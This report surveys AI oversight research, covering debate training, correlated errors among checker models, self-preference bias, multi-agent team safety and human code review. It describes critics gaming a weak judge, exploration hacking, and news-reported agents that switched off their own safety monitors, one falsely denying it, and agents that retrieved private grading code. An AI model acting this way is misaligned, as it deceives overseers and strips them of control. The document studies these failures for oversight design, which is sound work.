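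The two extra points matter less than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. The researchers found each peak by checking the model's answers against known ones, which is impossible for work with no known answers. A developer training a model on such work would see only the reward. Without a critic, the reward keeps rising after accuracy has begun to fall, so she would probably train for too long. With debate, training too long would have lowered accuracy only slightly in this experiment.

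Some of this stability may instead come from slower learning, since a model that learns more slowly may take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by three quarters, and they used only about half of each batch to train the generator.

The critic's training may also have mattered, since in preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, debate did about as well as the judge alone, or worse. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found no measurable benefit from selecting more damaging critiques, perhaps because choosing among a few drafts changes a critic much less than training does.

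Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the generator had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster.

### Critics that exploit the judge

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, debate training worked only once they had restrained the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the judge was swayed by their length, and the critic won almost every debate. They report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. They therefore set word limits of 50, 100 or 150 in different runs and deducted reward from critics that exceeded them. Training went similarly under all three limits. They think that debaters will exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them.

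The 150-word limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error in a long solution. The limit also didn't make the critic honest. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only from votes against the generator. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and announced catastrophic flaws in capital letters.

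Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Some dishonesty is tolerable if the critiques lower the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones. If a critic gets the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, right answers receive an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05, so training still favours right answers even though the judge rejects most of them. If the judge rejected everything, the generator would have nothing to learn from.

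This may explain the result of a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Wells and colleagues also used a weaker AI judge to train a generator and a critic on mathematics. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious critiques, so reward hacking got worse during debate training.

The two teams used different models, problems and constraints. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on MATH, an older and easier set of problems. The model could already solve most of them and judge solutions well. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and harder problems, left the private reasoning long and restricted the critiques instead.

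When problems are easy, a critic that reports only real errors can win few debates. If the generator is right 95% of the time, that critic can win at most 5% of debates, and to win more it has to persuade the judge that right answers are wrong. If the generator is right 70% of the time, the critic can win up to 30% honestly. This could explain why the experiments had different results, but it would also mean that critics become more dishonest as generators improve. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

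Giving the generator a chance to reply can help when the judge is very weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written verdicts to under 50 words. Its verdicts were most reliable when the generator could rebut the critique, less reliable with a critique alone and least reliable with no critic. With a rebuttal, the generator nearly matched the accuracy it had reached under the stronger judge with one critique. However, the arguments were poor. The critic routinely invented quotations when there was no rebuttal, and the generator's rebuttals made accusations in capital letters.

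A critic may also recognize the right answer but fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers used the right answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the critic's arguments too rarely changed them.

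### What would justify trusting a debate-trained system

A model can do well in these experiments and still be unsafe to rely on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch considers a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking data.

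The argument rests on four claims:

| Claim | Do the training experiments test it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught both debaters to play about as well as they can. | In part |
| 2. When both play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. | In part, on questions with known answers |
| 3. That share stays small while people use the agent. | No |
| 4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors. | No |

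To test the first claim, Kenton and colleagues made earlier and later versions of the generator and critic play one another. Neither side improved much after about 40% of training. But a model can stop improving before it has found the best strategy. It might even deliberately avoid making a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and consider the lack of a reliable way to rule it out a major gap. Brown, Kirch and colleagues report early evidence that it may be more serious in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

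Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of whether debate can correct a model that starts out misaligned. They instructed the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and its accuracy reached a similar peak. An aim acquired in earlier training would probably be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt. Debate also gives an accurate reward only if both sides try to win, so Kenton and colleagues assume that training begins before the models are misaligned enough to collude.

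The evidence about prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, is less encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play it, and the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. The right incentives may therefore not be enough if models can't learn the strategy those incentives favour. But this was a weak test, because the models had only about a billion parameters and the prover received at most 20 rounds of updates.

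The second claim requires a protocol that withstands obfuscated arguments, and existing theory provides one only under certain conditions. Debaters must also be able to defend true answers step by step, which may be impossible for some judgments about research. Finally, the human judgments that the debate ultimately relies on must contain little systematic error.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias in their argument about 62% of the time. Researchers classified 194 of the judges' explanations. Only 13 alluded to a bias, and the judges who gave those 13 were no better at resisting it.

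Training also needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so Buhl and colleagues assume an AI judge that imitates human judges. Arnesen and colleagues built an early example by tuning a judge on human verdicts. Kenton's judge was an ordinary language model, and the weaker AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did not respond to debate as people did. The share of wrong answers would also have to be small. Even at its peak, Kenton's debate-trained generator got about a quarter of the mathematics problems wrong, and its error rate in research could be higher.

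To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the agent while it is in use. Debates would score every answer and action, and developers would update the model at regular intervals. The training experiments didn't try this. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on new problems of the kind the model had trained on, so their results don't show what happens when the tasks change.

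The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs at least 30. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But a dishonest agent might concentrate its errors in a single run. Over 100 runs, a 1% error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, as many as one run contains. This is why the developers reset the data centre each time, although Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating. Testing this claim would require attempts to sabotage research in the planned setting, rather than more debates about mathematics.

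The sketch also doesn't cover settings where one bad action could be catastrophic, because further training can correct the agent only after it has acted. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to examine several possible actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

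## Experiments on separate AI makers and checkers

A second AI system, whether it debates, criticises or approves, helps an overseer little if it misses the same faults as the first. Role separation therefore assumes that the second system will catch faults the first one misses, and most of the relevant experiments test only this assumption. They measure how often models make the same mistakes, or whether models are too lenient towards their own work. A few experiments divide real tasks between makers and checkers, but these are small or use a single company's models.

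### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers faced the same question when they developed *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978. Programmers write several versions of one program separately, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority result. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). According to a blog post by Ganssle, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million automated tests. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that the number of inputs on which more than one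 failed was substantially higher than it would be if the failures were independent.

Supporters of the method disputed this. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had misdescribed their work. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. Their result means that engineers can't calculate the combined reliability of several versions by multiplying their failure rates. Extra versions can still be useful, since two reliable programs that sometimes fail together can be safer than one.

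A likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people who work separately still make the same mistakes. Language models probably have more in common than those programmers did, because developers train them on much of the same text. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have also made extra versions of a program so cheap to produce that people are experimenting with the method again.

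### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 71 models, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

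Even unrelated models would probably share more wrong answers than random picking would produce, because some wrong answers look plausible to anyone who doesn't know the right one. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A buyer may therefore be unable to tell how closely two models are related. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size.

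Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, calculate:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of ten-option questions right. If their answers are independent, both are right 49% of the time and they pick the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so they agree on 50% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is the agreement above chance (0.15) divided by the most there could be (0.50), or 0.3. Independent models score 0. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so two models that give the options nearly equal probabilities don't count as opposites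 when their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. All the models came out before 2025, and newer training methods may have changed the trend.

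Even if the trend continues, fewer faults may slip through, because better models also make fewer mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 20% of faults, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, will both miss 8.8% of faults. If each misses 5% and the correlation is 0.6, both will miss 3.1%. But the second checker helps less in the stronger pair, where it catches 38% of the faults the first one misses, compared with 56% in the weaker pair.

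Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss in a larger panel. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people served as the right answer. A standard formula converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

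effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. On two other sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

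People often disagree about these questions too, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that models tend to give and most people don't. Majority voting is also a poor way to combine reviews meant to find faults, because a real fault matters even if only one reviewer finds it. In Litvak's test with psychology papers, the systems together caught far more of the planted errors than the best one alone.

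### Does a different model help?

The obvious remedy is to use checkers from different model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, with pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families. Both models in a pair judged the same true and false claims. For the comparison between families, the researchers used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

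| Type of probe | Pairing | Correlation between errors | False claims that both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the correlation each time but hardly changed how often both models accepted a false claim. Arithmetic helps explain why. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each checker's error rate to 17% lowers that share to 8.0%. A weaker checker can still be the better addition if its errors are independent, but using a different model family leaves the errors far from independent.

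*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small effect. Groups of models selected for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could be due to chance.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An overseer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

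The check therefore gives only a minimum for the share of false claims. In the experiment, up to 37% of the claims that two models accepted in their written answers were false, but the check alone could establish only that at least 11% were. It works less well for models trained to be consistent, which produce fewer contradictions but may be just as wrong.

### Do models favour their own work?

A checker might also let faults through because it prefers its own writing. An early study by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), summarised in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), found that leading models could recognise their own outputs and tended to favour them. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger its preference, and further training could increase both. Barzdukas and colleagues added a warning about this bias to a small model's instructions,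 but it corrected none of the model's unjustified choices.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for the bias in judges that use a *rubric*, a list of requirements to mark as met or not met. In two of their tests, a program could check every requirement, so the researchers knew the right verdicts. They measured how often a judge marked failed requirements as met, then divided its error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

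| Judge | Following instructions: ratio (95% interval) | Writing code: ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |

Of the 12 judges tested, two had a ratio significantly above 1 on instructions and eight did on code. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts on code were right. Its error rate on other models' programs may have been so low that even a modest error rate on its own programs produced a large ratio. On instructions, a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

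The ratio also doesn't show whether a model is favouring its own work or repeating a mistake. A model that misreads a programming problem may write a faulty program and then approve it because of the same misreading. It is more likely to catch the fault in a program by another model that misread something else.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested a related explanation, that a judge picks its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. They repeated four earlier studies, but replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picked the other model's answer as often as its own, self-preference could not be the reason.

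On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it picked other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often. Gemma 2 9B, however, still favoured its own inferior replies to open-ended requests by 22.9 points. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but they use the same figure for something different in their abstract, so the exact number may be unreliable.

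*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices that five older models made between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by the same five models. Some models wrote more appealing text than others, and some judges favoured model-written text more than others did. After allowing for both differences, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The data could not reliably have revealed an effect smaller than about four points. In a second published dataset, models favoured their own text by 15 points, but that text repeated what each model would have answered anyway.

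The judges did favor model-written text in general. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Self-preference is therefore probably real for some models and tasks but smaller than the early studies suggested.

Shared errors would be a problem even without self-preference. An organisation can limit favouritism by hiding who wrote the work or by using another company's model as the judge, but neither measure helps if both models learned the same wrong dose for a drug. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge a fixed set of claims that none of the models had written for the experiment, and pairs of models still accepted many of the same false claims.

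Goel and colleagues found a similar problem when nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

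### Comparing self-review with separate review

A more direct way to test role separation is to have both the maker and a separate checker check the same work. In Sion and April's trial, the separate verifier caught only about five more planted faults than the builder's own tests, and a verifier from another company did no better than the builder. The trial is too small to settle which kind of separation helps, but it does not support the idea that a different company's model is automatically the better checker.

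Park and Choi compared three ways to decide whether an agent should keep its changes to a sign-up page. When the agent judged its own changes, it kept all of them, and later changes erased 19% of its best result. When a stronger judge decided after reading the page, 44% of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When the third evaluator, which could see the number of sign-ups, decided, the agent ended with better results than when it judged itself.

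That evaluator could have helped both by giving the agent useful numbers and by blocking bad changes. To separate these effects, Park and Choi also ran a version in which the agent received only the evaluator's decision to accept or reject each change. The average score was almost as good, at 110 compared with 113, so most of the benefit seems to have come from those decisions.

This pilot tests part of the proposed role separation, because the researchers kept the evaluator's data out of the agent's reach. But the size of the effect is uncertain because the visitors were simulated and there were few rounds.

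*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested 12 reviewing systems on 30 scientific papers containing 357 planted errors, and found that how well a checker does depends heavily on what it knows and can look up. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models already knew that literature.

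No system in that study reviewed its own work, so the study can't show whether separating the maker from the checker helps. But the gap between the best and worst models was so large that an organisation could easily lose more by choosing a poor checker than it gains from the separation.

### When a team of agents shares the work

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines how dividing a task among several agents affects safety. In one experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

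The agents couldn't achieve both goals, so they had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of those cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a manager divided it among eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program. Every agent in a team used the same model. The researchers tested each arrangement with each of five Claude models, typically about 30 times. The table gives the difference from the ordinary team's safety score, in percentage points.

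| Model | One agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with both lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +53.5 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +15.8 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +7.3 | +36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +5.3 | +19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.5 | +10.9 |

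The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had by far the largest gap between one agent and a team. But in a second experiment, where agents built a news recommender and had to balance limiting misinformation against getting page views, it had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Testing a model alone, or testing a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

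To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem when they noticed it. Some said another agent should fix it, some argued it didn't need fixing, and some ignored it. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*.

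Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender, where something else must have mattered more. The researchers observed these behaviours without controlling them, so even the 84% doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

#### What helped and what didn't

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of review in which a coder could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it. The reviewer was an additional agent, another coder or the manager. In one version, the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole program and request changes if they found a problem. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Group chat helped only some models.

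In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program and made one coder the *safety lead*, who was responsible for meeting them and could change any file. Together, these measures brought the sepsis results within the range of single agents, including those instructed to take responsibility for safety.

Neither the safety lead nor the document was dependable alone. On the recommender, the safety lead alone raised the average safety score by only 1.5 points, and the document alone raised it by 5.3. Using both added 8.5 points, while using a single agent added 12.4. The document didn't make agents test more often on the sepsis task, so it probably worked by making their decisions more cautious.

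The researchers also asked teams to write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. A model scored the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, teams scored worse than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised their scores above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap between teams and a single agent was smaller to begin with.

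#### How close this comes to role separation

The ordinary team divides the work of writing a program among several makers rather than separating makers from checkers. The review arrangements come closer to that separation, and their poor results are a good reason not to assume that an approval step makes a team safer. But the reviewers used the same model as the coders, approved the program piece by piece, and worked in the same folder, so the experiment doesn't show how a well-equipped outside checker would have done with the finished program.

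The scores also measure poor trade-offs, rather than the faults or deception that checkers usually guard against. A team that caught fewer sepsis cases had usually saved more money, so it had made a worse trade-off, at least by the standard of a single agent. Nobody planted faults for the reviewers to find or instructed any agent to deceive them.

The safety lead violates role separation because it could rewrite the code it was responsible for checking. Sion and April forbid their verifier from repairing anything for this reason. An organisation might get the benefits of both a safety lead and role separation by making one checker responsible for the whole program, letting it block a release, and leaving repairs to the coders. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

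## What organisations and reported incidents show

Companies that use AI agents already combine human approval, AI checkers and limits on what an agent may do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams. Its main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that were in use or in a pilot.

The survey's claim that 74% of these systems depend mainly on human evaluation overstates what it measured. Only 31 people answered the question, and they could tick several methods. About 23 (74%) ticked human checking, 16 ticked checking by another model and 13 ticked fixed rules. Human checking was therefore the most common method, but not necessarily the main one in three-quarters of the systems.

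In the interviews, every team that used an AI judge also used human reviewers. The judge scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers along with a random sample of the others. The random sample can reveal errors in answers the judge was confident about.

The teams also limited what their agents could do. Of 60 surveyed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Some agents could read a company's live systems but not change them, while others could make changes that took effect only after passing automatic checks. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do if a reviewer misses something.

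Pan and colleagues recruited people largely through AI events and professional networks, and they left out projects that never reached a pilot. They collected the data between April and November 2025, and many agents now work for much longer without interruption than they did then. They describe the results as qualitative evidence about how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

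### Code review when output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a single company. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026.

The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers went from covering about 19% of changes to about 84%. Since the total number of changes roughly tripled, these percentages translate into approximately the following numbers:

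| What human reviewers did | Of every 100 changes before | Of the 310 changes that replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is weak evidence that review still worked, because developers reverse a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of patching it. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposed changes are faulty. At first, reviewers stop six, and developers later reverse one of the four that get through. Then reviewers hurry and stop only three. If developers also know the code less well, they might notice and reverse only one of the seven that get through. They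 would then reverse about 1% of changes both times, even though more faults reached users the second time.

Bug fixes per developer grew an estimated 2.6-fold, faster than the 1.8-fold growth in all changes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

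Public code shows a similar pattern, though its cause is less clear. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI research software from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code. For the developers they call "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

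*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-generated and human-written changes within the same projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Most of the AI-generated changes received no review, and AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. When people got involved, they were often giving the agent its next instruction instead of judging its work. A manager who counts human comments could therefore overestimate how much checking people do.

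Familiarity with the code seems to matter less than it used to. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people wrote changes with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code had their work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true for changes written without AI.

### How much review a reliability target requires

An organisation that can't review everything has to choose what to review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much human review an organisation would need to reach a given level of reliability. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about past patients, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Under the proposed policy, any verdict below a chosen level of confidence would go to a person. Then:

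overall accuracy = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 29.6% of Sonnet 5's cases and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes, so a person could catch more of them by reading fewer cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and no threshold met the target short of sending every case to a person.

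This is a lot of review for a few points of accuracy, partly because Chatrath and colleagues wanted statistical assurance that a system would meet the target on new cases. They therefore aimed above the target, and Sonnet 5's estimated accuracy with review was 85.6%. For a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of cases for every system.

Chatrath and colleagues used no human reviewers in this study and instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. If they were right only 70% of the time, the formula would give about 80% for Sonnet 5 and 75% for GPT-5.4, which would miss the target. The 70% figure may be more realistic, since reviewers would receive the harder cases and, in many workplaces, would see the AI's verdict before forming their own. An organisation should measure its reviewers' accuracy before using such a calculation to decide how many it needs.

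### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Reviewers may also become less accurate over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that operators of automated systems get less practice as the automation improves, and so are least prepared to take over when it fails.

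They describe two ways human review gets worse. The first, which they call approval fatigue, is that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The second is that people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire it. Developers may then make the problem worse by training models on tired reviewers' approvals, which rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

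Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence:

- Experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
- Chatbot users mistook fluent writing and the mere presence of citations for signs of accuracy.
- People preferred and trusted models that agreed with them more.
- People who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity in recordings of their brain activity.

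The evidence that reviewers' attention declines is stronger than the evidence that their skill does. Much of this evidence comes from people who were writing or using chatbots, not from people who had reviewed agents' work for months. Reduced brain connectivity while writing an essay doesn't show that the writer will later miss more errors. Researchers would need to follow the same reviewers over time and measure how many faults they catch. The results from the company that doubled its output don't settle the question either, since reviewers who approve more changes without comment may be tired, less skilled or short of time.

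Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results to assess, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't prove that it will fail.

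Their proposed remedies include changes to software and changes to working conditions:

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Make reviewers think before approving | Record a verdict before seeing the agent's; answer a question about what the approval assumes |
| Ask for fewer decisions | Review a complete piece of work at once; leave routine properties to automatic checks |
| Measure how well people review | Plant known errors; track whether review time falls as work gets more complex |
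| Preserve skill and attention | Do some work without AI; take breaks; rotate between tasks |
| Remove reasons to approve | Choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval; drop targets for volume |

Some of these measures will probably do little alone. Participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues recorded an opinion before seeing the AI's answer and still moved strongly towards it. Volume targets look easier to fix. At the company that doubled its output, the reviewers were developers whose own output management wanted to double, so every careful review took time from work that counted towards the target.

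Planting errors seems the most useful remedy, because it also lets people estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors and 90 real ones, they probably missed about 60 of roughly 150 real errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them to judge staff instead of improving oversight.

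### Agents that weakened their own checks

Better reviewers can't help much if an agent can change what they see. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, of its agents weakening safety monitoring during internal coding work. One agent, told not to send messages in the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

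OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring switched off. It did not know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to avoid monitoring. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

The motive matters a great deal for predicting what such agents will do next, but less for preventing these failures. An agent without permission to change its monitor can't switch it off, whether by mistake, out of excessive zeal or to hide something. Of the four kinds of separation, these cases lacked separate permissions.

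This is hard to arrange because a coding agent's job may be to edit the program that contains the monitor. The monitor therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, and people should get an alert when it stops reporting. The healthcare practice that Ferris and Bonilla describe had no such alert when one of its audits stopped. The false denial is also a reason to check the monitor's status directly instead of asking the agent.

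Permissions help only if agents can't get around them. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. They had built on access that other agents had gained. A rule separating the agent from its evaluator would not have been enough here without stronger barriers to enforce it.

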